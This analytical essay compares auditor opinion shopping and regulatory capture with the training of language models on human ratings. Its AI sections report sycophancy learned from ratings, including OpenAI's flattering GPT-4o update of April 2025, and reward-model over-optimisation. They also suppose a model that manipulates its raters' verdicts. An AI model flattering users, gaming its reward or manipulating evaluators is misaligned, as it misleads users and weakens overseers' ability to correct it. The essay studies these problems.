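# Does capturing an evaluator require intent? Auditor shopping and the training of AI on human ratings

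## Auditors, raters and the question of intent

Opinion shopping is the practice of choosing or keeping an auditor according to how favourable its report is likely to be. Regulators usually treat it as misconduct, but a very similar pattern could arise without any misconduct. If lenient auditors keep their clients longer than strict ones do, companies will end up with lenient auditors, even if no auditor sets out to be lenient. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem when they train language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. The models come to tell people what they want to hear, which is known as sycophancy.

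### A warning and a change of auditor

Perma-Fix Environmental Services, an Atlanta company that treats radioactive waste, lost $36 million in 2013. About $28 million of that was a write-down of goodwill, the premium it had paid for earlier acquisitions. In April 2014 its auditor, the accounting firm BDO, warned in its report on the year that falling revenue, repeated losses and a shortage of working capital raised substantial doubt about whether the company could continue in business. In the trade press article *Perma-Fix Warns of 'Substantial Doubt' About Financial Future* (Dillon, 2014), a company spokesperson attributed the warning to professional caution, saying that "auditors are black and white" and judge by past numbers.

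Ten weeks later the audit committee of Perma-Fix's board dismissed BDO, which with its predecessor firm had audited the company since 1996, and authorised managers to engage Grant Thornton. The company gave cost as the reason in its *Form 8-K* (2014), the notice that a US public company must file when it changes auditor. It also reported no disagreement with BDO over accounting or the scope of the audit, and declared that nobody had asked Grant Thornton beforehand what kind of opinion it might give. Another sore point was that in late 2013 the company had withdrawn its accounts for 2010 to 2012 because of tax errors, and BDO had then changed its opinion of the company's internal controls to unfavourable. That could have soured relations, but it could also have given the committee a respectable reason to look elsewhere, since BDO had audited the faulty accounts.

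Grant Thornton's audit report on 2014 contains no warning. In Perma-Fix's *2014 Annual Report*, it appears on the page before BDO's report on 2013, which does contain one. The audit fee did fall, from $399,000 to $278,000, or about 30 per cent.

It is hard to say whether the new auditor was more lenient or the company was in better shape. Perma-Fix (2015) announced a profit of $796,000 for the last quarter of 2014 and reported that it had met the requirements for removing the warning. Its working capital had gone from a shortage to a surplus of about $0.8 million. But revenue for the full year had fallen again, from $74.4 million to $57.1 million, and the company had made another loss, though only $1.3 million. So one of BDO's three grounds for doubt no longer applied, and the other two remained in some form. BDO might well have dropped the warning too, but nobody can know, because it did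 not audit 2014. Everyone involved may have been honest, but a company that had changed auditors to get rid of the warning could have left much the same records.

### What an audit is, and who pays for it

In an external audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are reliable and follow accepted accounting rules. The company's managers prepare the statements, and shareholders, lenders, suppliers and regulators use them. These users want the statements checked because managers have reasons to make the figures look good, including pay that depends on results.

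However, the outsiders do not choose the auditor. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein in MIT Sloan Management Review, described an arrangement in which the company under audit hires and pays the auditor and can dismiss it at will. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 transferred the appointment from the managers of listed US companies to an audit committee of directors, the kind of body that replaced BDO. But the committee is still part of the company's own board, and the company still pays the auditor.

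Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein thought that auditors very rarely collude with clients on purpose. In their view, an auditor with an interest in keeping a client weighs the evidence in the client's favour without noticing. The Perma-Fix case would not require even this unconscious bias. If two honest firms differ in how strict they are, a company can move from the stricter to the more lenient one without any auditor's judgement changing.

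Honest firms can differ because a going-concern opinion, as accountants call a warning like BDO's, rests on judgement. Accounts ordinarily assume that the company will go on trading, as a "going concern". Under PCAOB's *AS 2415*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, the auditor must consider whether there is substantial doubt about that assumption for a period of up to one year beyond the date of the accounts. The auditor looks at what the ordinary audit work has turned up, such as recurring losses, a default on a loan or the loss of a main customer. If these raise substantial doubt, the auditor asks for management's plans to sell assets, borrow, cut spending or raise capital, and estimates how likely the plans are to work. If the doubt remains, the auditor adds a paragraph to the report that must contain the words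 "substantial doubt" and "going concern", and may not soften it with an "if". (The paragraph does not mean that the accounts are wrong. BDO found Perma-Fix's 2013 accounts fairly presented.)

Two careful people could read the same plans and disagree about whether they will work, and a later failure does not show who was right. Under the standard, a client's collapse within a year of a report without the warning does not by itself mean that the auditor did the work badly. Auditors therefore have considerable room to be lenient in ways that no outsider could call an error.

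Companies, especially those short of cash, have strong reasons to prefer the lenient reading. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) lists the usual consequences of a going-concern opinion as a bad market reaction, a lower credit rating and difficulty raising capital. The study it summarises also found that troubled firms which shopped for opinions received fewer such warnings. Perma-Fix's bank cut the company's credit line from $18 million to $12 million in the week of BDO's warning, after the company missed a condition of its loan. The bank and the company had settled those terms the day before BDO signed its report, so the cut is better evidence of the company's financial state than of the warning's effect.

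### How developers train a model on ratings

A language model begins as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. A large model at this early stage was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with other politicians, an executive order and fragments of a calendar. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stopped.

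Part of that further training uses human ratings. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it write two answers, and a rater picks the better one. Raters are often contract workers, though developers also use other language models in their place. The rater may prefer an answer because it is correct or clearer, or because it is longer and sounds confident. The record usually shows only which answer the rater picked.

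Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the developer uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. It gives each answer a number. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the standard formula, set out for instance in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), turns the difference into a probability:

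P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A leads by one point, they should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 per cent. The developer adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the raters' choices. The model can then score any number of new answers without a person looking at them.

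The last stage changes the language model itself, which specialists call the policy and treat as a set of probabilities over possible answers. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training program then calculates which way to move each parameter to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and moves it a very small distance in that direction. This method is called gradient descent. The cycle repeats many thousands of times, with new answers each time. The calculation uses the scores but not the reasons behind them, so an answer that scored well because it was true gets the same reinforcement as one that scored equally well because it was flattering.

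*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes a similar process, but with rewards from several sources, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training on human ratings is also only one part of what developers now do after the first stage. Lambert describes a newer kind of training in which a computer checks answers directly, as is often possible in mathematics and programming. Ratings matter most for qualities that no program can verify, such as tone, tact and helpfulness, where it is also easiest to please a rater for the wrong reasons.

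### Goodhart's law and the hopeful reply

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A reward model is a measure that developers turn into a target, and Goodhart's law describes what happens to it fairly well. As training continues, the score keeps rising, while the quality of the answers improves for a time and then declines. Lambert mentions policies that became wordy and confident without becoming more helpful, and others that repeated rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gave these a high score. Lambert also recounts a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, built a reward model from each half, and trained a policy against only one of them.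 After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. This limits over-optimisation, but Lambert regards some of it as unavoidable wherever the target is itself a learned model.

Optimists can reply that no measure has to last forever. When the scores stop reflecting the quality of the answers, people can notice, collect new ratings of the answers the policy now gives, and repair the reward model before training continues. Developers already have the means to do this. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes "offline" training, which uses a fixed set of ratings, from "online" training, in which new ratings arrive as training proceeds. A flawed measure might be good enough if people keep correcting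 it before its errors grow large.

The person resetting the clock needs a second source for the time, and the clock must not affect it. Suppose that an answer has a true quality *q*, that raters would give it a verdict *v*, and that the reward model gives it a score *m*. The total error then has two parts:

m − q = (m − v) + (v − q)

With new ratings, developers can detect the gap between the reward model and the raters and shrink it by retraining, but they can't detect the gap between the raters and the truth. If raters err at random, their errors mostly average out. But if they overrate a certain kind of answer, each round of retraining makes the reward model reproduce that error more exactly, and the policy moves towards the answers the raters overrate most. The reply therefore depends on having a corrector (an auditor, a rater or anyone else whose job is to catch and fix another party's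 errors) whose verdicts the corrected party does not distort.

User feedback helped OpenAI release a flawed update in April 2025 and then helped expose the flaw. The update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later judged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company went with the users. Four days after the rollout started, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because of early usage and internal signals, which again included user feedback. Users can help correct a model, but their approval was least informative about this flaw because flattery tends to win approval.

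Capture usually means a lasting shift in a corrector's verdicts, or in the choice of who gives them, that favours the party being corrected and happens because that party depends on the verdicts. Perma-Fix's change of auditor suggests how this might happen without anyone intending it, if many companies made similar changes for honest reasons and the stricter auditors lost more clients as a result.

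If an evaluator can be captured without intent, does that also describe what happens when a language model learns to please its raters? The cases differ in that a company picks its auditor, while a model in training does not choose its raters, and training changes the model's answers while the raters may stay the same. On a rival account, a capable model represents what its raters believe and chooses its answers to change their verdicts. That would be manipulation in the ordinary sense, and a developer who tried to correct it with more ratings could be in a worse position than one whose raters merely liked flattery.

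## Whether the word "capture" already implies intent

The word "capture" comes from the study of government regulators, where it describes agencies that serve the industries they are supposed to control. One influential definition, from Carpenter and Moss (2014) in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, requires intent. Under this definition, capture occurs only when regulation, as written or as applied, "consistently or repeatedly" moves away from the public interest and towards what the regulated industry wants, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". On an equivalent definition for auditing, a company that ended up with a lenient auditor without intending to would not have captured that auditor.

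The intent has to be the industry's, meaning that some part of the industry must have knowingly pushed regulation away from the public interest. The regulator may be honest, and Carpenter and Moss accept that officials who have absorbed an industry's outlook may not notice how much of it they have absorbed.

### Stigler's inference from effects

Carpenter and Moss were reacting to a tradition that goes back to the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The state can keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or enforce fixed prices, and in return the industry gives political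 parties votes and resources. Stigler assumed that people devise and use political systems rationally, so he saw little point in scolding regulators. He thought criticising the federal railway regulator for favouring railways was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries.

One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted low limits, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler therefore expected states to allow heavier trucks if they had many farm trucks, good roads, and long average rail hauls, on which trucks competed less. Data from 48 states fit this prediction. The three variables accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana had a more blatant rule, which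 is hard to explain by anything to do with roads. A truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, could carry 7,000 pounds, but a truck that served only one station could carry 14,000.

Effects can therefore be good evidence of intent when innocent explanations fit them badly. But in a 1975 note that Carpenter and Moss quote, Stigler went further and wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". As a general rule this is circular. The theory is that those who gain from a regulation obtained it, and the evidence that they obtained it is that they gain. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss also quote, observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some.

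The charge of circularity applies to the step from benefit to purpose, but it is a little unfair to the rest of Stigler's work. He said the theory would be contradicted if a group with a large stake and low political costs lost to one with a smaller stake and higher costs. The trucking figures could also have come out differently.

In ProMarket (2021), Carpenter gave two more reasons to distrust that step. He noted that the drug companies with the most to gain from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both. He also argued that a neutral regulator can favour established firms simply because it has more data on them.

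For example, suppose a regulator approves a product only if it is fairly sure that fewer than 3 per cent of units are defective. An established firm reports a defect rate of 2 per cent from 10,000 units, and a newcomer reports the same rate from 100. If the regulator allows two standard errors for chance, it can conclude that the established firm's true rate is below about 2.3 per cent, but only that the newcomer's is below about 4.8 per cent. It therefore approves the established firm's product and asks for more data on the newcomer's. The established firm gains an advantage even though nobody lobbied. Carpenter reports that a model of a regulator that learns in this way fits the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's theory does.

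### What Carpenter and Moss would accept as proof

This is why Carpenter and Moss do not accept benefit to an industry as proof of capture. An industry can also gain because an agency drifted, because of a coincidence or a mistake, or because a regulation served the public and happened to suit the industry too. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- set out a model of the public interest that argument or evidence could defeat;
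- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive alone does not meet the last standard, since regulated industries nearly always have one.

Hardly any case meets this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, probably comes closest. According to Stigler, the board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss think proof that the airlines played a part is hard to find.

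Another textbook example of capture has held up less well. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the range of broadcast frequencies, which limited the competition that existing stations faced. Later scholars attributed the decision to the broadcasters' quiet influence. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion of the same book, report that the historical record contains essentially no evidence for this, and that listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, adds that the broadcasters were divided, and that some of them gave expansion its strongest support. Someone who inferred intent from benefit would therefore have blamed some broadcasters for a decision they had opposed.

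Carpenter and Moss admit that their high bar may lead them to under-diagnose capture. They accept this risk because they think over-diagnosis is far more common, and because critics who allege capture often then demand that the government abolish the regulation. This seems reasonable for accusations against particular firms, but it is less suitable for someone who designs an institution and wants to know whether its verdicts are drifting, whoever is to blame. Verdicts could drift because strict auditors lost clients for many unrelated reasons, and an investigator would then find no intent.

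### Accounts that need no corrupt intent

Carpenter and Moss's definition may not cover what a chapter in their own book describes. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) looks at the American agencies that relaxed bank rules in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. In one example, while a California customer was suing Citibank over credit card late fees, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which put them beyond the reach of California law. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. Yet the officials may have sincerely believed that freer markets would make credit cheaper, and Kwak thinks that position was plausible at the time.

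Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through "shared but not explicitly stated understandings about the world" and that, like traditional capture, can lead to regulation that serves the industry. In his account, regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks.

Experiments suggest that such ties matter even when they are arbitrary. In one that Kwak cites, the Swiss army had assigned trainee officers to platoons at random, and the trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. In another, experimenters labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz. The labels were effectively random, but other players offered the stars more money.

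In finance these ties mostly favoured the banks. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. In early 2011 the head of the agency that regulates derivatives said that probably more than 90 per cent of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations. These figures show that the industry had access, but not that access changed any decision. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, because people's beliefs always have several possible explanations. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post about the chapter, Kwak (2013) says that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from plain ideology.

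Kwak expects sophisticated industries to cultivate their regulators on purpose. But he also calls cultural capture an unavoidable by-product of necessary contact between people, and writes that it is "not necessarily capture as strictly defined in this volume". Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to it as to other forms of capture. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if firms deliberately set out to cause it for their own benefit and the public suffers.

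In Kwak's account, regulators come to see things differently, much as an auditor may unconsciously lean towards a client. In ProMarket's collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales describe a process in which nobody's views need to change. They call it the Chomsky effect, after the linguist and critic Noam Chomsky, and it occurs when the experts who design regulation come disproportionately from people whose existing beliefs suit an industry. A BBC journalist once insisted to Chomsky that he was free to write what he wanted. Chomsky replied that he was not accusing the journalist of censoring himself, but that the journalist would not have had the job if he had believed something else.

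This is close to opinion shopping with honest auditors, since every expert may be sincere and the bias comes from the choice of experts. It is also hard to identify, because elected politicians are entitled to appoint people who agree with them. Lancieri and Zingales propose comparing appointments with campaign promises. A politician who campaigned against monopolies would fail this test by appointing a judge who was very lenient toward them.

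The political theorist Dennis Thompson and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig use the word "corruption", rather than "capture", for a related idea. According to Lessig (2013), in *Institutional Corruptions*, Thompson defined institutional corruption by contrast with individual corruption. Newhouse (2014), in *Institutional Corruption*, describes the theory as trying to explain why Congress systematically departs from its proper purpose. Individual wrongdoing is part of the explanation, but so are general features of the legislative process.

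In *"Institutional Corruption" Defined*, Lessig defines institutional corruption as the consequence of "an influence within an economy of influence" that illegitimately makes an institution less effective, especially by weakening public trust in it. He calls this definition "consequentialist", meaning that it depends on effects, and adds that current rules may well permit the influence. Amit, Koralnik and colleagues (2017), in *Institutional Corruption Revisited*, likewise write that institutional corruption is typically viewed as legal and systemic. Lessig's best-known example, which he calls dependence corruption, is a Congress whose members depend on campaign donors when they should depend on voters. A member who never sells a vote may still give more weight to donors' concerns. An auditor who works for shareholders but needs the company's fee is in a rather similar position.

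Like Stigler, Lessig looks at effects, but he avoids circular reasoning because he does not infer a purpose from them. He still has to show that the influence caused the harm, and people can dispute which influences are illegitimate.

### A dispute about words and a dispute about causes

Some of this disagreement is only verbal. Suppose everyone agreed that bank regulators had come to think like bankers, that this had hurt bank customers, and that no bank had planned it. Kwak could call this cultural capture and Carpenter and Moss would not, but they would agree on the facts. Carpenter and Moss describe cultural capture as a potentially powerful way for special interests to undercut the public interest, though they doubt that "corruption" is the right word for it.

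Usage is not very consistent either. In a shorter statement on ProMarket, Carpenter gives a rough version of the definition that leaves out intent. Wallach complains that several chapters of the 2014 book find capture on much weaker evidence than its introduction demands.

The review article *Theories of Institutional Corruption* sensibly suggests handling such disputes by having theorists justify a definition by its usefulness for a particular project. Carpenter and Moss wanted to make accusations of capture more rigorous, and a strict definition helps with that. But it doesn't help us find out whether evaluators can become lenient without anyone planning it, because it rules out unplanned capture from the start.

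Whichever word we use, we still have to ask what caused the shift and whether it would have happened if nobody had wanted it. Karthik Ramanna, another contributor to the ProMarket collection, doubts that researchers can answer this for regulators. He argues that firms that buy influence usually find ways to avoid detection, and that nobody can identify cultural capture without an agreed idea of the public interest. He compares both theories to Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary object that orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to find. But regulators may be unusually hard to study, because an agency makes a limited number of big decisions, each different from the last. Auditors and raters judge thousands of similar items, so researchers can at least compare one evaluator with another.

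### Where the intent may lie

When capture is intentional, the intent may lie with whoever chooses the evaluator, with the evaluator, or with the party or thing being evaluated, and there may be intent in more than one of them. In government regulation, these are usually three separate parties: a politician, an official and an industry. In an audit, the company being evaluated also chooses the evaluator, through its board. When developers train a language model on human ratings, they choose the raters, who evaluate a model that may or may not be capable of intent.

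What a party intends also matters. A company may change auditors because it honestly thinks the old one was too gloomy. It wants a more favourable report but does not mean to mislead anyone.

A definition used to answer the causal question should describe the shift and its source, and treat intent as a separate matter. The earlier definition of capture does this. It describes what can be called "corrector capture", a lasting shift in the verdicts, or in who gives them, that favours the party being corrected and results from that party's dependence on the verdicts, whether or not anyone intends it.

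"Favours" must mean that the verdicts become better than the work deserves. A company that gets clean audit reports because its finances have recovered has not captured its auditor. In the notation used earlier for ratings, the gap between the verdict *v* and the true quality *q* must grow in the party's favour. Measuring that gap requires some independent idea of quality, just as Carpenter and Moss require a model of the public interest.

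The table applies both definitions to four cases, extending Carpenter and Moss's from regulators to auditors.

| Case | Who must intend something | Carpenter and Moss | Corrector capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | The party evaluated and the evaluator | Yes, if repeated | Yes, if the effect lasts |
| Opinion shopping with honest auditors | The company, as chooser and party evaluated | Only if it knowingly seeks a worse audit | Yes, if lenient auditors replace strict ones |
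| A regulator comes to share the industry's outlook | Nobody, though the industry may | Only if the industry set out to cause it | Yes, if the industry's stake in the decisions caused it |
| A favourable rule adopted by mistake | Nobody | No | No |

Bribery fits both definitions, except that the effect of a single bribe for a single verdict is too brief for either. Perma-Fix's one change of auditor would not count as capture without evidence that BDO would have been stricter about the 2014 accounts. Capture also does not require deliberate shopping. Companies might part with strict auditors after quarrels over the accounts, without looking for lenient replacements. The shift toward leniency would still result from dependence, because such quarrels arise only where a company needs a good report.

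A shared outlook is harder to classify. If banks court regulators because regulators' decisions affect their profits, and the regulators adopt the banks' view, the shift results from the banks' dependence on them, even if nobody set out to change their minds. That dependence isn't the cause if the regulators learned the same ideas at university. Kwak mentions academic finance, conservative think tanks and the election of deregulating presidents as other reasons for the policies he describes, so real cases are likely to have both kinds of cause.

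A policy adopted by mistake falls outside the definition at first, but an industry or a union can preserve it. The economist Andrei Shleifer gives an example in the ProMarket collection. Between 1987 and 2017, the number of fires in the United States fell by 43 per cent, while the number of firefighters rose by 54 per cent. Fire crews now also rush to medical emergencies, which in Shleifer's view saves few lives, if any. He thinks that people who did not understand the data introduced the policy, and that firefighters' unions have since made it impossible to remove. A lenient audit rule could likewise be adopted by mistake, and it might become corrector capture if an industry then kept it in place.

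The definition also excludes Carpenter's cautious regulator, because the evidence justifies its doubts about newcomers. It excludes agencies swayed by outsiders, such as an environmental agency influenced by environmental groups, because those groups are not the party being corrected. It excludes an evaluator who was always biased, unless something increases the effect of that bias. For example, raters who have always liked flattery are not captured for that reason alone. But if training on their ratings makes a model flatter more, their verdicts will rise further above what the answers deserve, and the definition will apply even though the raters have not changed.

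## What the evidence on auditor switching shows

In 1988 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defined opinion shopping by its purpose, describing it as "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment". The treatment must be designed to help the company meet its reporting objectives, "even though that treatment might frustrate reliable reporting". Under this definition, a company that ended up with a lenient auditor by accident would not have shopped. The auditor only has to be willing to support the treatment, and may sincerely think it is right.

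Researchers can observe which auditor a company had each year, what opinion it received and how its finances looked, but they can rarely observe its search for an auditor or the reasons for it. They therefore have to infer the company's purpose from its actions and their results. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Clients' Audit Opinion Shopping Behavior* that the SEC's definition of opinion shopping covers more than the audit opinion, which is all that most studies look at.

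### Opinions before and after a switch

The early studies found no sign that switching auditors got companies more favourable opinions. Chow and Rice (1982) compared companies that had received a qualified opinion, in which the auditor states a reservation about the accounts. Those that then changed auditors were no less likely to receive another qualified opinion than those that stayed, according to Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024), in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*. Krishnan (1994) also found no general improvement after a switch, but found that companies that switched had been treated more strictly than those that stayed. Krishnan suggested that this strictness, more than the unfavourable opinion itself, had prompted them to leave.

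More recent data seem at first to show the same thing. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, examined 30,333 sets of annual company accounts in the United States between 2004 and 2012. Among companies that had received a going-concern warning the year before, 84 per cent of those that kept their auditor received another, as did 82 per cent of those that switched. The counts in the paper imply that companies were more than twice as likely to switch after a warning (about 17 per cent) as after a clean report (about 7 per cent), though switching apparently brought them very little benefit.

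### The opinion a company would otherwise have received

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, rejected this kind of comparison. To tell whether a switch helped, we need to know what opinion the same company would have received in the same year if it had kept its auditor. Last year's opinion and another company's opinion are both poor substitutes.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a company that received a warning last year has an 80 per cent chance of another if it stays with its auditor, and a 65 per cent chance if it switches. If 100 such companies switch, about 65 will receive another warning. About 80 would have received one if they had all stayed, so switching spares about 15 of them. But anyone who compared only their audit opinions before and after the switch would conclude that switching usually fails.

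Comparing these companies with ones that stayed can be even more misleading. Suppose another 100 companies each have a 60 per cent chance of a warning if they stay and a 70 per cent chance if they switch, perhaps because a new auditor would be wary of them. They all stay, and about 60 receive a warning. The switchers have the worse record, with 65 warnings against 60, even though every company made the choice that lowered its own risk.

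Lennox's method estimates the missing probabilities in two stages. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied it to American data from 1996 to 1998, with 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one. The first stage is a statistical model of how likely a company is to receive an unfavourable opinion, given its previous opinion, profits, debts, size and other characteristics. The model allows each of these to matter more or less when the auditor is new. It therefore gives two probabilities for every company:

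- P₀, the chance of an unfavourable opinion if the company keeps its auditor;
- P₁, the chance if it switches.

The second stage tests whether companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors when P₁ was lower than P₀, after allowing for other known reasons for dismissal.

American companies, like the British companies in Lennox's earlier study, would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to switch auditors. Earlier American studies had found no such effect, which could have been because the United States has stricter rules on disclosing a change of auditor. Lennox's findings suggest that the method those studies used was a better explanation.

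The 2014 study shows the same thing within a single set of data. Choi and colleagues applied Lennox's method to the companies whose repeat-warning rates had looked almost identical, and found that companies were much more likely to switch auditors when the model predicted that switching would help.

Studies disagree on whether companies shop successfully over going-concern warnings. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, found that US companies shopped successfully for opinions on their internal controls, the kind of opinion that BDO had changed to unfavourable at Perma-Fix. Shopping over going-concern warnings had no significant effect when they included it in the same model. Desai and colleagues note that this study covered only clients of the Big 4, the four largest accounting firms. Their own sample, from 2004 to 2015,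 included clients of smaller firms. They found that companies shopped successfully after a warning, more often by moving to a smaller firm than to a Big 4 firm. This difference in samples may explain some of the disagreement.

### Troubled companies after 2004

*Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality* (Chung, Sonu and colleagues, 2019), the study behind the American Accounting Association's 2019 release, is by the same four researchers as the 2014 paper. It covers only distressed companies, meaning those with a loss or a negative operating cash flow in a given year. According to the association, the sample had 11,628 company-years from about 3,560 companies, and the researchers classed 57 per cent of it as opinion shoppers. Of these, 16 per cent received a going-concern warning, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

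Strict auditors can raise false alarms, so fewer warnings need not be bad. It therefore helps to look at companies that did fail. Of the 142 that filed for bankruptcy, 45 per cent of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19 per cent of the non-shoppers. This large gap suggests that the shoppers escaped some warnings that investors could have used.

The researchers also found more misstatements in shoppers' accounts, but only among those that had switched auditors. Shoppers that kept their auditor were no more likely than non-shoppers to restate their accounts. Chung and colleagues similarly report that the higher rate of missed bankruptcies was concentrated among the switchers.

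### How many shoppers chance would produce

The method behind the 57 per cent figure counts a troubled company as an opinion shopper if it switches auditor when P₁ is lower than P₀, or stays when P₁ is higher. A company that keeps its auditor out of habit therefore counts as a shopper if staying happens to give it better odds. Switches are uncommon (about 8 per cent of company-years in the 2014 sample). Most of the 57 per cent were probably companies that kept their auditor, so the figure does not show that most troubled companies shop for opinions.

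We can work out roughly how many shoppers the method would find if companies paid no attention to the likely opinion. Let *d* be the share of companies that switch, and *s* the share for which switching offers the lower risk of a warning. If the two are unrelated, then:

share classed as shoppers = s × d + (1 − s) × (1 − d)

With *d* at 8 per cent and *s* at 50 per cent, the method would class half of all companies as shoppers. If *s* were 42 per cent, it would class about 57 per cent as shoppers, the same share as in the study, even though no company had shopped. The American Accounting Association does not report *s*, so we can't tell from its headline figure how common deliberate shopping is.

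The definition also accounts for some of the gap in warnings. Suppose the companies in the first invented example, with risks of 80 and 65 per cent, tossed a coin to decide whether to switch auditors. Those that switched would count as shoppers and receive fewer warnings than those that stayed. The gap would still be evidence that the choice of auditor matters, but not that any company had chosen its auditor to avoid a warning.

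The second stage of Lennox's method is better evidence, because it shows that companies switch auditors more often when switching helps them, which would not happen if they switched at random. Even so, Choi and colleagues classed only 1,004 of 2,524 switches (40 per cent) as opinion shopping. For the rest, the model did not predict a lower risk from the new auditor. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of auditor dismissals in the United States in the late 1990s, which is probably closer to what most people mean when they ask how common the practice is.

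But even a pattern too strong to be chance does not show what companies intended. They may also leave strict auditors after a quarrel or because extra checks have raised the fee, so inferring a purpose from the pattern would repeat Stigler's step from effects to intent.

The model may also attribute the effects of a company's recovery to its new auditor. For example, Perma-Fix's working capital recovered in the year it changed auditors, but the 2014 model does not include working capital. If recovering companies often switch auditors, their clean opinions will make new auditors look more lenient than they are.

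### A different view or a more pliable auditor

Choi and colleagues distinguish two motives for shopping. A company may think its auditor is too pessimistic and look for one that honestly takes a different view, or it may look for one that will give in to pressure. Both kinds of company should receive fewer warnings, but there is a clear reason to expect a worse audit only in the second case. An auditor that gives in over a warning may also give in over other parts of the accounts, and may want a higher fee in return.

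The researchers measured audit quality using discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow, and the discretionary part is what its sales, equipment and similar facts do not explain. Large discretionary accruals suggest that managers have made heavy use of their freedom to choose accounting figures. With other factors held at their averages, these accruals came to about 8.9 per cent of assets for companies that had switched to shop for an opinion, and 4.0 per cent for companies that had switched for other reasons. The first group also restated their accounts more often, including to lower their reported profits, and paid between 6 and 13 per cent more in audit fees, depending on the sample. The results held when the researchers excluded cases where the auditor had resigned.

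The researchers conclude that shopping weakens auditors' independence. The restatements are the most persuasive part of the evidence, since they are later admissions that the accounts were wrong. The accruals are harder to interpret because they were unusually large in both directions. The researchers think that some companies were taking many losses at once to make later years look better, but a strict new auditor could also have insisted on the losses. The higher fees could be a reward for leniency, or they could cover the risk of taking on a troubled client, as the researchers acknowledge. (Perma-Fix's fee fell, so on this measure it does not look like a company that paid for leniency.)

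Even if some companies get worse audits after switching, that doesn't show that their new auditors changed their standards to please them. The American Accounting Association reports that, in the 2019 study, audit firms that took on more of the switching shoppers also tended to do poorer work for their other clients. Most of these firms were outside the Big 4. One explanation is that they were less demanding in general and companies moved to them. The researchers put more weight on the pressure on a new auditor, which has start-up costs to recover and can't easily afford an early dismissal.

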